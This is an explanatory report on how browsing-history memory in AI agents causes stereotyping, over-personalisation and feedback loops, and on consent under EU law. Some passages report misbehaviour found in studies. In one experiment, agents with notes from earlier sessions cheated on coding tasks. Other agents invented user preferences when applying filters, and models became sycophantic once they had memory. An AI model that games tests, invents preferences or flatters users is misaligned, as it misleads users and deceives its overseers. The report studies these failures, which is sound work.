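For users who weren't White, recommendations shifted slightly, by one to three percentage points, even when the model answered that race played no part. These shifts probably come mostly from requests that only hinted at race, because when users who weren't White stated their race, the models nearly always acknowledged its influence. Dialect alone made little difference. Mentions of organisations and activities associated with a racial group had a larger effect, and these are much closer to what a browsing history contains.

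In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, OpenAI researchers Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) found much lower rates of stereotyping in real conversations. They took about 1.1 million opening messages that people had sent to ChatGPT and generated new replies as if the user had a different first name. Interpreting a request for "ECE" projects as early childhood education for a woman but electrical and computer engineering for a man, for example, would count as a harmful stereotype.

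ChatGPT's replies vary at random, so some pairs will look stereotyped by chance. If both names get each answer half the time, a quarter of pairs will match the stereotype and another quarter will reverse it. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtracted one from the other:

net rate = (share of pairs that match the stereotype) − (share that reverse it)

For gender, the net rate on a random sample of chats was below 0.1% for the newer models. It was highest in open-ended tasks and exceeded 2% when the older GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote stories. The quality of replies did not differ significantly. The ratings came from GPT-4o and agreed well with people's ratings on gender but less well on race.

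Storing a user's name in ChatGPT's memory produced roughly twice as much stereotyping in GPT-4o mini as putting it in custom instructions. This may be because custom instructions come with a message to the model that the profile is "not relevant to 99% of requests".

This test probably understates bias in a personalised agent. The researchers point out that swapping names can't detect bias triggered by what people write about or how they write. An agent with Robin's log has ten entries to draw on besides a name. Comparing replies in pairs could also miss a small but consistent difference in recommended salary, because neither figure looks like a stereotype on its own.

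Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, tested how conversation topics affect what a model infers about the user. They wrote 14,000 short conversations in which a user asked about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits, some of them stereotypically associated with a group. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal numbers to detect which group the model associated with the user.

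After six rounds on stereotypically Asian topics, the probe detected "Asian" in 98.8% of conversations with Gemma 2 9B, compared with 7.4% after neutral topics. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 24.6% and zero. When the user asked "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group no more than 2% of the time, but the assumption did affect their responses to less direct requests. For example, when asked for a story about the user at a festival from their own culture, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

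When users stated their gender and then discussed interests associated with another, the probe still detected the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of Llama's conversations. These are small models from 2024, and a probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. But the result matters for browsing histories, which consist almost entirely of pages about foods, hobbies and products.

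### Agents, memories and real histories

Several studies from 2026 examine tasks closer to what a web agent does. *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities* (2026) found that models recommended more expensive venues to users with higher incomes. These venues were also farther from the neighbourhood's centre, had fewer visitors and attracted a more economically mixed clientele. Recommending pricier venues may simply be good service, but what a user can afford doesn't explain the other differences, which the paper attributes to the models' expectations about how richer people live.

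*The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (2026) found that only a couple of models steered users towards areas according to race when given a basic housing search request. Adding context generally increased the number that did. Personalisation also adds context, so it may make this steering more common.

The evidence on job searches is mixed. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that models acting as recruiters scored women 0.82 points lower on a ten-point scale when an advert used assertive, ambitious language. Men's scores didn't change. The effect largely disappeared when models judged how interested a job seeker would be in the advert. This is encouraging for agents like Robin's, which act for the job seeker. However, the models in Born and colleagues' experiment also advised job seekers, and their advice differed by gender. Perhaps models stereotype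 more when they propose a salary or set priorities themselves than when they rate an existing advert.

Work on memory is less developed. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) found that adding user profiles to memory significantly changed how 11 of 15 models performed on tests of emotional understanding, with differences between demographic groups. In *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026), adding simulated memories to a demographic profile increased stereotyping by GPT-5.1. But the memories came from survey answers that already correlate with group membership, so the model may only have received the same information twice. *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (2026) found that demographic personas irrelevant to the task could make agents worse at completing it, although it assigned the personas to the agents rather than to users.

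None of these studies tested whether an agent with real people's browsing histories treats groups differently. Luca and colleagues used real purchases but asked models only to guess gender. Eloundou and colleagues used real messages but varied only the user's name. Priyanshu and colleagues came closest to testing an agent's decisions, but with invented users and no long-term memory. The risk to Robin is therefore inferred from these results, but it is plausible because the same kinds of model would read the log.

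### A counterfactual test

A developer could test for stereotyping by giving an agent two versions of the same history. The entries relevant to the task stay the same, and only an entry that signals identity changes. The developer then measures how much the probability of some action changes:

Δ = P(action | request, T, S₁) − P(action | request, T, S₀)

T stands for the task-relevant entries, and S₁ and S₀ are the two versions of the identity-signalling entry.

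Suppose Robin asks for bookkeeping jobs. The relevant entries are the two visits to the job board, which show an interest in part-time work but not in working from home. One version of the log contains the cot blanket, and the other replaces it with a picnic blanket bought from a general shop at the same time and price. The developer runs each version 200 times, because an agent may behave differently from one run to the next, and checks whether the agent applies a "work from home" filter. All the results below are invented.

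| Version of the log | Runs | Filter applied | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cot blanket | 200 | 62 | 31% |
| Picnic blanket | 200 | 22 | 11% |

The difference is 20 percentage points. Its standard error is

√(0.31 × 0.69/200 + 0.11 × 0.89/200) ≈ 0.039,

which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 12 to 28 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The developer should also swap two entries that say nothing about identity, such as the lentil curry and some other vegan dish. If that moved the result by 20 points as well, the agent would merely be unstable.

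The same runs can show where the bias enters. Suppose the system stored the memory "is expecting a baby" in 180 of the cot blanket runs and retrieved it in 90. The agent applied the filter in 50 of those 90 runs (56%) and in 12 of the other 110 (11%). Without the retrieved memory, it behaved as it did with the picnic blanket. The developer would then know to check the memory and its retrieval before retraining the model.

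One pair of logs tests only one user and one signal, so a proper audit would need many users and many signals. Someone also has to decide which entries are relevant to the task, and people could reasonably disagree. An expectant parent, for example, might welcome the filter. The test measures whether the cot blanket influenced the job search, but not whether the user would have wanted it to.

### Users who want their identity considered

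Some users want their identity to influence recommendations. A Black student who mentions being Black when asking about universities may want to hear about historically Black ones. Kantharuban and colleagues argue that ignoring such a signal would deny the student a service that other users get automatically. In their tests, White users got similar recommendations whether or not they mentioned their race, while other users had to reveal more about themselves to get results that reflected their race. An agent that ignores identity may therefore still favour the people its defaults suit.

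This is a good reason to let users bring their identity into a task, but a much weaker reason to let the agent guess it. A Muslim user can tell the agent to choose halal restaurants, and it can follow that instruction without assuming anything about the user's views on wine, clothing or work. Robin could give the same instruction when booking dinner with the neighbour. But spelling out every preference takes effort, and people whose preferences differ most from the defaults would have the most to spell out. Users could reduce that effort by stating an identity once and choosing which kinds of task it should affect.

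### Remedies and their limits

The most obvious remedy is to remove sensitive attributes from the agent's memory. Proxies make this less effective than it sounds, because harmless-looking entries can stand in for what the developer has removed. Suppose 5% of users are Muslim, and that 60% of them visit a website listing prayer times, compared with 1% of everyone else (again, invented figures). For a user who has visited the site, the probability of being Muslim is

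(0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.76

Deleting a memory that reads "is Muslim" achieves little while the visit it was inferred from remains in the browsing log. Deleting every entry that correlates with religion would also remove much of the data that makes the agent useful.

Priyanshu and colleagues tested removing individual attributes. Blocking financial information cut the gap for flights to $20 or less, while blocking employment increased GPT-5.5's gap for insurance from $122 to $171 a month. The flight result follows from the study's design. The 32 invented users covered every combination of traits, so a user's finances could not be inferred from their job and neighbourhood. In real life they often can be, so blocking financial information would probably work less well.

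Telling the model not to stereotype is easy, but the evidence that it works is weak. When Luca and colleagues told the models to avoid bias and stereotypes, the models linked somewhat less stereotyped product categories to each gender and declined to answer in 2% to 7% of cases. When they did answer, they guessed gender about as well as before, and their explanations still relied partly on stereotypes. A precise constraint works better than a general instruction. In Priyanshu and colleagues' tests, a numerical price limit brought the gap between rich and poor users close to zero for most of the capable models.

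Developers can also change the model itself. Eloundou and colleagues found that the last stage of training, which rewards preferred answers, made harmful gender stereotypes roughly three to twelve times less common on selected tasks. Neplenbroek and colleagues adjusted the models' internal numbers during a conversation to match the identity the user had stated, which worked well. When the user hadn't stated one, they tried to steer the models towards having no information about it, but some answers mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. An agent working from a browsing history usually won't have a stated identity to match.

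An editable profile would let Robin delete "is expecting a baby" before it affected a job search, but this helps only with assumptions the system has written down. The models in Neplenbroek and colleagues' study formed new assumptions from each conversation and seldom revealed them when asked. Even if Robin corrected every line of the profile, the agent could draw the same conclusion the next time it retrieved the entry for the cot blanket. Correcting the profile would also need to change how the agent treats the underlying entries.

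Audits can detect effects that a profile page doesn't show. *The Personalization Trap* recommends that developers check, before adding memories to a model's input, whether this creates gaps between groups on tasks where identity shouldn't matter. The counterfactual test checks for such gaps in an agent's actions. The developer makes the changes artificially, so the test doesn't require data on anyone's real religion or ethnicity.

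Testing whether real Muslim users get worse results is harder, because the auditor has to know which users are Muslim. Asking them creates a new sensitive record, which someone could leak or misuse. Inferring their religion from browsing repeats the original mistake and would count Robin as Muslim. Researchers could instead use records from volunteers, such as the Amazon customers in Luca and colleagues' study, who agreed to share their purchases and answered questions about their gender, age, race and income. They could give these records to a shopping agent and compare what it offers each group, without asking a company to collect sensitive data about all its users.

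## How past behaviour narrows and distorts what the agent offers

An agent can serve Robin badly without making any assumption about a group. Suppose Robin's partner is away and Robin asks for "a dinner recipe for Saturday". The agent retrieves the memory "prefers vegan recipes" and searches only for vegan dishes. That memory comes from Robin's own clicks, not from a guess about Robin's religion, gender or income, but it is irrelevant to this meal.

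Over-personalisation means applying stored information about a user where it is irrelevant, outdated or unwanted. Most of the evidence comes from chatbots, but a few researchers have tested agents that take actions.

### Memories applied in the wrong place

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,700 test items for 20 users whose histories were long simulated conversations. Some questions had nothing to do with the user, so a good answer would leave out the user's details. Without memory, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 out of 100 on these. It scored 77.6 when it retrieved past conversations directly and 38.0 with MemU, a system that condenses conversations into summaries. Across six models and all types of question, memory lowered the overall score by 26.2% to 61.1%.

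The near-perfect score without memory means little, because a chatbot with no information about a user can't bring up the user's details. The gap between the memory systems is more informative. Hu and colleagues found that these systems retrieved something even when nothing stored was relevant, and that the models then gave the retrieved text more than twice as much weight, for its length, as the question.

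Letting the system retrieve no memories when a question doesn't need them seems to help. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 chat models with a first step that decided whether to use memories. With this step, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 99.3 out of 100 for avoiding irrelevant personal details, compared with 26.5 when the researchers instead put a written profile of the user into every request.

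Agents can make the same mistake in their actions. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, gave eight models memories about a user's private life and then a professional task that required calling a software tool. In one scenario, the user liked to skim novels, and the agent chose a "quick" check instead of a "comprehensive" one before a large update to a product catalogue. With such memories, the models worsened between 38% and 83% of the critical settings, compared with 5% to 12% with neutral memories.

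These are worst-case figures, because the researchers revised each scenario several times to make the effect as large as possible. Part of the effect also came from words shared by the memories and the tools. When Dabas and colleagues removed this overlap, 41% of the effect remained for GPT-5.4 and 85% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) also found that memory made personal agents choose wrong settings more often, and attributes this to the lack of any check on whether a retrieved memory should be used. A web agent might similarly learn that Robin books Dr Hale's first slot of the morning and then choose a 6 a.m. flight.

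The error can begin when the agent writes the memory. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had a user tell an agent to prioritise speed during one small coding job. Depending on the model, 77–99% of the notes recorded speed as a lasting goal, and only 32 of 575 notes tied it to that job. An agent could similarly record one search for a hotel near a station as "prefers hotels near stations".

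### Invented preferences

Sometimes the agent acts on a preference that isn't in the history. In Kim and colleagues' tests, one request for computer monitors included an instruction to apply "my preferred condition and review threshold". The agent found that the user bought open-box goods, but it found no review threshold. It reasoned that the user probably wanted well-reviewed products and ticked the "4 stars and up" filter.

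The request made this mistake more likely because its wording implied that a threshold existed. The agent should have reported that it couldn't find one. Kim and colleagues write that such inventions often concern ratings or prices, because the agent assumes that everyone wants higher ratings or lower prices. But in a breakdown of one model's personalisation errors, nearly half were failures to retrieve the right entries, and inventions were less common.

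A filter that the agent invents can do lasting damage, because if the browser logs the agent's click on "4 stars and up", the history will contain evidence of a preference that the user never expressed.

### Loss of variety

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MemBubble*, measured how memory affects the range of answers a chatbot gives. They took 1,000 preferences from real conversations and wrote a question for each that concerned the same kind of choice in a different situation. For example, someone who preferred the programming language Python for one kind of program might ask about a language for another. Six models, including GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash, answered every question ten times, and another model grouped the answers that amounted to the same thing. Tan and colleagues then calculated the entropy,

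H = −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ,

where pⱼ is the share of answers in group j. Suppose ten requests for a dinner idea produce four Italian dishes, three Indian, two Thai and one Mexican. The entropy is about 1.85. If memory changes this to eight lentil curries and two chickpea stews, it falls to about 0.72. (These dinners are invented.)

Five memory systems reduced entropy by an average of 34.1% compared with no memory. The share of questions for which all ten answers amounted to the same thing rose from about 6% to about 34%. When the model received the user's whole history, entropy hardly changed on average, although it fell by about a quarter for Claude Haiku 4.5. The narrowing therefore seems to come mostly from selecting or summarising a few items, which then dominate the answer. PACMEM's short list of memories might have the same effect.

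A person usually asks a question only once, so less variation between repeated answers doesn't prove that any single answer left out something useful. Wang and colleagues tested for such omissions more directly. They compiled about 20 possible answers to each of 100 requests for advice, marked which would be useful to each of 50 users, and counted how many of the useful ones a model mentioned. GPT-5.4 mentioned 87.4% with no information about the user, 66.4% with retrieved conversations and 34.2% with a profile. All 13 models mentioned fewer useful answers with either kind of information.

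The size of this effect is uncertain. A statistical analysis in the same paper estimates that a profile lowers the share of useful options by about 0.055, far less than the drops in the main results.

*PersonaMem-v3* (2026) extends this kind of testing to recommendation feeds and agent tasks. One failure it tests for is "personalization fatigue", in which a system keeps promoting something the user has had enough of.

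### Agreeing with the user too readily

A language model is sycophantic when it agrees with the user at the expense of accuracy. Usually it agrees with an opinion the user has just stated. If the model has memory, an opinion the user stated months ago can also sway its answer to a question that doesn't mention that opinion.

*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested two models with seven memory systems on five kinds of question. In one kind, the assistant should rank a laptop with better specifications above the user's favourite. On plain factual questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right 74.3% of the time without memory and between 56.3% and 63.4% with the memory systems. The share of answers that followed the user's mistaken belief rose from 18.7% without memory to between 32.0% and 42.7% with it. The researchers built these questions so that the memory pointed to a wrong answer,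 so the assistant would follow mistaken beliefs less often in everyday use.

Memory of past conversations can make a model too lenient or too harsh. In Liang and colleagues' tests, some users had asked for sympathy after a painful event. Notes from those conversations led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to prefer the weaker of two poems 55% of the time when the user had written that one, up from 21%. Other users had complained that earlier feedback was too soft. After those conversations, Claude Opus 4.7 reported flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%.

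A browsing history contains few stated opinions, so a web agent would have to infer them. If Robin has used the same accounting software for years and asks which is best for a small business, the agent might infer that Robin prefers that product and put it first despite poor reviews. None of these researchers tested sycophancy with opinions inferred from browsing.

### The feedback loop

All of these errors can become worse if the agent learns from its own actions. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent's cycle with two equations:

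aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

In the first equation, the model π chooses an action a based on the current input x, the memories R retrieved from the store M, and the goals g. In the second, an update step U produces the next store from the current store, the input, the action, the website's response o, and any sign of success r. The action chosen in the first equation is an input to the second, so a choice based on an old memory affects what the agent stores next.

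In Robin's case, the loop would start when the agent retrieves "prefers vegan recipes", ticks "vegan" on the recipe site and opens a stew recipe. The browser would add the visit to the history. Neither Kim and colleagues' log format nor Yang and colleagues' has a field for who acted, so the entry would look the same as if Robin had clicked. The next time a model summarised the history, it would count the stew as another vegan choice by Robin.

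In an invented example, Robin starts with ten recipe choices, six of them vegan, and the agent always picks a vegan recipe as long as vegan recipes are in the majority.

| Stage | Vegan share of the whole log | Vegan share of Robin's own choices |
|---|---|---|
| Robin has made 10 choices | 6 of 10 (60%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| The agent has made 10 more | 16 of 20 (80%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| The agent has made 30 in total | 36 of 40 (90%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
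| Robin then picks 10 meat dishes | 36 of 50 (72%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |

Robin would have to pick 33 meat dishes before the vegan share of the whole log fell below half. If the agent counted only Robin's own choices, three would be enough. A less rigid agent that picked vegan recipes 60% of the time would leave the share at about 60%, but Robin would still need nine meat dishes to change the majority.

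*Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) presents the same loop as an advantage, because each result gives the agent new information about the user. That is true when the user reacts to what the agent did, as when Robin rejects the stew. But if Robin cooks it, the agent learns much less, because Robin never saw the alternatives.

Nobody appears to have observed the whole loop in a web agent.

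| Study | What the system did | Source of its memories | Did its own actions enter the memory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Chatted | Simulated conversations | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Chatted | Profiles and invented conversations | No |
| Xiang and colleagues | Answered questions | Simulated conversations | No |
| Tan and colleagues | Answered questions | Real conversations with chatbots | No |
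| Dabas and colleagues | Called software tools | Invented statements about users | No |
| Kim and colleagues | Operated real websites | Invented browsing histories | No |
| Liang and colleagues | Gave feedback, wrote code and did simulated tasks | Scripted sessions | Partly |

The closest evidence comes from an experiment by Liang and colleagues, in which agents spent ten sessions on the legitimate task of repairing outdated software tests and kept notes. The agents then attempted coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 cheated in 74% of these tasks with its notes and 29% without them, while Claude Fable 5's rate hardly changed. An agent's record of its own legitimate work can therefore distort what it does later. However, these notes described how to fix tests rather than what a user liked, and the researchers scripted the sessions in advance.

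### A gift, a shared computer and a changed habit

The cot blanket in Robin's log is a single purchase, and the gift wrap suggests it was for someone else. A cautious system would store no preference from it. A less cautious one might return to the baby shop when Robin next asks for a present, which would make the interest look current. Firefox keeps a memory longer when later activity supports it, so if the agent's own visits counted as activity, they could prolong the mistake.

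A shared computer is harder to deal with. Suppose a relative uses Robin's browser to buy running shoes every spring, in a larger size than Robin's. The entries are accurate, recent and repeated, so waiting for more evidence wouldn't help. When Robin asks for shoes in "my usual size", the agent may choose whichever size appears more often. Separate browser profiles would solve this only if the relative remembered to switch.

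Suppose Robin finds a full-time job in May. Robin might mention it in a conversation, but the only sign in the browsing history is that visits to the job board stop. Xiang and colleagues tested the easier case, where the conversation reveals the change, and the systems still had trouble. With a small model, Qwen3-8B, the memory system A-Mem retrieved both the old and the new preference in 98.6% of cases, but the model answered correctly in only 24%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered correctly 77.7% of the time with the full conversation and 56.9% with the memory system Mem0.

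In *PERMA*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) simulated users whose preferences emerge and change over many conversations. Memory systems that linked related conversations did better than plain retrieval, but they still struggled to keep a consistent picture of the user over time and across subjects.

### Spending history and prices

An agent could use the prices Robin usually pays to steer Robin towards more expensive goods. This differs from charging Robin more than other customers for the same product, though a shop could do both.

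The closest evidence from a web agent is a single log published by Kim and colleagues. A user asked for cruise excursions that matched "my usual preferences and budget", and their history pointed to a budget of $30 to $70 per person. The agent selected the price bands "$50–$99.99" and "$100 or more", explaining that these would cover the middle of the range and slightly above. This hid every trip under $50 and included trips costing far more than the user normally spent.

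One log isn't enough to establish a general tendency, and other errors go in the opposite direction. In Dabas and colleagues' tests, memories of a very thrifty user pushed agents towards cheaper service plans, even when the task needed a better one. In Priyanshu and colleagues' flight and insurance tests, models did recommend more expensive options to wealthier users, but those models had financial details, not a list of past purchases.

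None of this shows that a shop or an agent's maker has deliberately used an agent's memories to make people pay more, but it is plausible, because a maker that earned commission on sales would profit from more expensive choices. A shop could also learn Robin's budget from the agent's search filters. If the agent searches for gifts between $50 and $70, the shop could list the $69 ones first, and Robin's purchase would then enter the history as evidence that Robin pays $69 for gifts. An agent could hide the budget by searching a wider price range and comparing the prices itself.

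Researchers could adapt the counterfactual test for stereotyping to look for steering, using two histories that differ only in past prices.

### When users want a narrower choice

People often use an agent to avoid looking through every option. When Robin types "book my usual doctor", the agent should offer only that doctor. Even in Tan and colleagues' test, someone who likes Python for one program may well want it for the next. The researchers accept that people could disagree about when a stored preference applies.

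Wang and colleagues also asked people to rate how useful the personalised answers were. Larger changes in a model's behaviour didn't bring matching changes in usefulness, and they acknowledge that some of the behaviour they count as risky may be welcome. For instance, adapting to a user's mood can be comforting in a personal conversation, even if it can be a fault in a factual answer.

This defence of narrowing is good when the user has asked for the usual thing, but weaker when the user is exploring, because people can't regret missing an option they never saw. Robin might be happy with the lentil curry and still have preferred the roast chicken. Satisfaction ratings can't detect this unless the person also sees what the agent left out.

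### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to also offer an answer made without memories. Robin's agent could show a few recipes from an unrestricted search beside the vegan ones. This suits open-ended requests but wouldn't help with one like "book my usual doctor".

Telling the model to be careful with the user's information works less well. Wang and colleagues had models consider whether that information was necessary before answering. Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding irrelevant details rose from 15.6 to 91.0, but the share of useful options it mentioned rose only from 30.6% to 38.9%. With no information about the user, it mentioned 83.0%. The model apparently stopped mentioning the user's details but didn't widen its choices much.

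Xiang and colleagues reminded DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memory only where appropriate. This helped when memory conflicted with evidence, but lowered accuracy by 13 to 21 percentage points on questions where the model should have used the memory. Asking "Are you sure?" made results worse on average with all four memory set-ups they report. In Tan and colleagues' tests, neither asking for varied answers nor raising the randomness of the model's output restored the variety that memory had removed.

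Expiry works for one-off purchases like the cot blanket and, more slowly, for changed habits. It does not help with the relative's shoes, and it could delete information that should be kept, such as a food allergy. The agent's own actions should not delay a memory's expiry.

Better records would deal with the loop more directly. If each entry showed whether Robin or the agent had acted, the summary could leave out the agent's choices. Google has been testing a separate list of Gemini's actions in Chrome, which could provide this information. *HabitusMem* (2026) describes a memory that records how credible each preference is, where it applies and whether the user has changed or withdrawn it. On two benchmarks, it was the most accurate compact memory for answering questions and the most consistent for using tools. It could store "looks for vegan recipes when cooking for two" if the history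 showed who was eating.

The agent often has to ask the user what they want. In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026), an agent can receive feedback from the user before and after it acts, and it updates its memory only when that feedback contains personal information. An agent built this way wouldn't treat a stew it chose for Robin as evidence of Robin's taste. Robin could answer a question like "Vegan again, or anything?" in a second, but questions still take up the user's time, so the agent should ask only when the answer would change what it does.

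## What counts as consent to learning from browsing history

Suppose Robin clicks a button that lets a browser's assistant remember things. The company that runs the assistant may treat that click as permission to read two months of past browsing history, draw conclusions from it and send those conclusions to other companies. Whether one click can authorise all this depends on where Robin lives and what the company explained on the screen beforehand.

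### What EU law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" sign of a person's wishes, given through a statement or a clear action. The company must be able to prove that the person consented, and withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it.

| Condition | What it means | How a browser could breach it |
|---|---|---|
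| Freely given | The person can refuse without losing something unrelated | Robin's bookmarks stop working unless Robin turns on memories |
| Specific | Separate purposes get separate choices | One button covers both memories and model training |
| Informed | The person knows at least who will use the data and for what | The screen promises "a better experience" and doesn't mention browsing history |
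| Unambiguous | The person does something to agree | The box is already ticked |
| Easy to withdraw | Stopping takes no more effort than starting | Robin starts with one click but has to write a letter to stop |

A stricter rule applies to data that reveals health, religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation and a few other sensitive attributes. Companies may not use such data unless an exception applies, and for a shopping or browsing assistant the realistic exception is explicit consent. For example, a user would have to agree expressly to the use of health data, not just to personalisation.

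A browsing history can fall under this rule even if no entry states anything sensitive. In the *Lindenapotheke* case of 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that online orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data, even when it is only probable that the medicines are for the customer. The same reasoning could make Robin's order of glucose test strips health data about Robin, although the strips aren't a medicine and Robin doesn't have diabetes. Norway's regulator applied the rule to users of Grindr, a dating app for gay, bisexual and transgender people. According to Europrivacy, a data protection certification scheme, the regulator fined the advertising company Xandr €8.6 million, partly for using data about the users' sexual orientation without a valid exemption. A visit to a clinic page with "anxiety-and-mood" in its address seems comparably revealing.

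The EU's ePrivacy Directive also requires a company to get consent before storing information on someone's device or reading information already there, unless this is necessary to transmit a message or strictly necessary for a service the user has explicitly requested. This is commonly called the cookie rule, but it applies to other information on a device too, including the browsing history on Robin's laptop. A browser maker that copies that history to a server probably needs consent, unless it can show that Robin asked for memories and that it couldn't make them any other way.

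### When a company can rely on something else

Consent is one of six legal bases for using personal data under the GDPR. *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (2026), a note by CIANum, France's advisory council on AI and digital technology, lists the others as contract, legal obligation, a task in the public interest, legitimate interest and the protection of someone's vital interests. Of these five, only contract and legitimate interest are of much use to a company that wants to personalise an agent.

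A contract covers whatever the company needs to do to deliver what the user asked for. If Robin tells the agent to book an appointment with Dr Hale, the agent can give the clinic Robin's name without separate consent. The company would find it much harder to argue that it needs a year of Robin's visits to recipe sites to make the booking.

Legitimate interest is more flexible. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, set out the test in its July 2026 *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*. The company must have a legitimate interest, need the personal data to pursue it, and show that the person's interests and rights don't outweigh it. The guidelines concern scraping, but the test is the same for an agent. A memory about vegan recipes might pass, but one about Robin's job search probably shouldn't, because Robin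 wouldn't expect the browser to store it and could suffer if an employer saw it. People can object to processing on this basis, but only if they know about it. A legitimate interest isn't enough to justify processing sensitive data.

Mozilla relies on both consent and legitimate interest as legal bases for memories in Firefox's Smart Window. Under its privacy notice, consent applies when users ask the assistant to remember something or deliberately provide information, and legitimate interest applies to "additional functionality" and a more personal experience. Learning from ordinary browsing therefore appears to depend on legitimate interest, even though Mozilla describes Smart Window as "completely optional and opt-in". Consent currently covers little, because the assistant can't yet create a memory on request, according to Mozilla's help page.

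The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. State laws mostly let companies collect data after giving notice and let people opt out of certain uses, such as its sale, although some states require consent for sensitive data. The difference matters for Firefox because Mozilla is releasing Smart Window in the United States and Canada first.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

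The European Commission's Digital Omnibus is a proposal to amend the GDPR, the ePrivacy Directive and several other digital laws. A separate part that delays deadlines in the EU's AI Act has been in force since July 2026, but the part on personal data was not yet law as of early December, so the current conditions for consent still apply. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed on a negotiating position on 21 October. Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027.

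Under the member states' text, companies could expressly rely on legitimate interest to develop and run AI systems. People could object whichever legal basis the company used. A narrow exception would cover sensitive data that ended up in training data by accident. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, if it couldn't, keep it out of the system's answers and away from third parties. The exception wouldn't cover a browser maker that had deliberately stored a memory about Dr Hale.

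The text keeps the consent rule for reading a user's device and the exception for a service the user has expressly requested, but adds that the exception includes the service's functions. A browser maker could argue that memory is a function of the assistant, so the new wording might weaken the rule for agents. The member states also decided to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

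### How Firefox's settings compare

Firefox meets some of the conditions easily. Ordinary Firefox works without Smart Window, and Smart Window works without memories, so Robin can refuse without losing anything else. Robin can also choose whether the assistant learns from browsing, from chats or from both.

Whether the user is properly informed is less clear, because the first memories may draw on up to 60 days of earlier browsing. Consent can cover data that already exists, so this isn't unlawful in itself. But Robin visited the clinic's page without knowing that an assistant would later read the history, and might otherwise have used a private window. To give informed consent, Robin would need to see before clicking that the feature uses past browsing. Mozilla could also let users choose the date learning starts from.

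Firefox stops updating memories while Smart Window is closed, but when the user reopens it, Firefox may use whatever they browsed in the meantime. Someone who tried the assistant for an afternoon and then went back to ordinary windows for a month could therefore supply that month of browsing by opening Smart Window again.

Withdrawal is the weakest part of Firefox's consent process. To stop the learning, users have to clear two boxes, one for browsing and one for chats. The assistant still uses existing memories by default, so users have to delete those separately. Some users will want to keep their current memories and only stop adding new ones. But others will assume that turning off learning also stops the browser from using what it has already learned. Firefox could satisfy both groups by asking users, when they clear the boxes, whether to keep their existing memories.

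If Mozilla relies on legitimate interest, the rule about withdrawing consent doesn't strictly apply to the GDPR side. Robin would instead have a right to object, which is legally different from withdrawing consent, though Robin would see the same switch for both.

### How Atlas's settings compared

In ChatGPT Atlas, which closed in August 2026, users chose whether to turn on browser memories, either during setup or later. Several other settings affected what happened to browsing data, according to an OpenAI help page.

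| Setting | Default | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Browser memories | Off until the user opted in | ChatGPT remembered facts from the pages visited |
| Include web browsing | Off | OpenAI trained models on the pages browsed |
| Improve the model for everyone | As already set in the user's ChatGPT account | OpenAI trained models on chats, including web content the user attached and browser memories that informed the chats |
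| Help improve browsing & search | On | OpenAI received diagnostic logs, which could include publicly known addresses |

Specific consent requires separate controls, but these overlapped. Suppose Robin turned on browser memories, left "Include web browsing" off and had chat training on. Robin then asked ChatGPT for help with a job application, and the answer drew on the memory "is looking for part-time bookkeeping work". OpenAI could train on that memory, although Robin had not agreed to training on browsing.

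OpenAI disclosed this, but Robin would have had to read the descriptions of two settings together to work it out. The label "Include web browsing" suggests that one switch controls everything that comes from browsing. A clearer design would have kept memories made from browsing out of training whenever that switch was off.

In *Planet49* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a pre-ticked box is not valid consent. A setting that is on by default is much the same, so OpenAI would have needed another legal basis for the diagnostic logs in Europe.

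Withdrawing consent to training also has limited effect, because it applies only from then on and data already used for training is hard to remove.

### The companies' case for opt-in controls

OpenAI argues in *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) that memories are useful and that users stay in control of them. Its example is a request to find all the job adverts a user viewed last week and summarise industry trends before an interview. Users could view their memories and archive those they no longer wanted. They could also use a switch in the address bar to stop ChatGPT from seeing a particular site, which prevented it from creating memories from that site. Parents could turn off memories for their children.

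Mozilla states that it doesn't train models on Smart Window interactions or sell the data to advertisers. Users can also connect their own model instead of using one Mozilla provides.

This improves on ordinary advertising. Robin would not normally see a readable list of what a tracker on the job board had inferred, or have a button to delete each item. A company that turns memories off by default also has to persuade people that they are worth having. One clear choice at the start may be better than dozens of small ones, which people would soon click through without reading.

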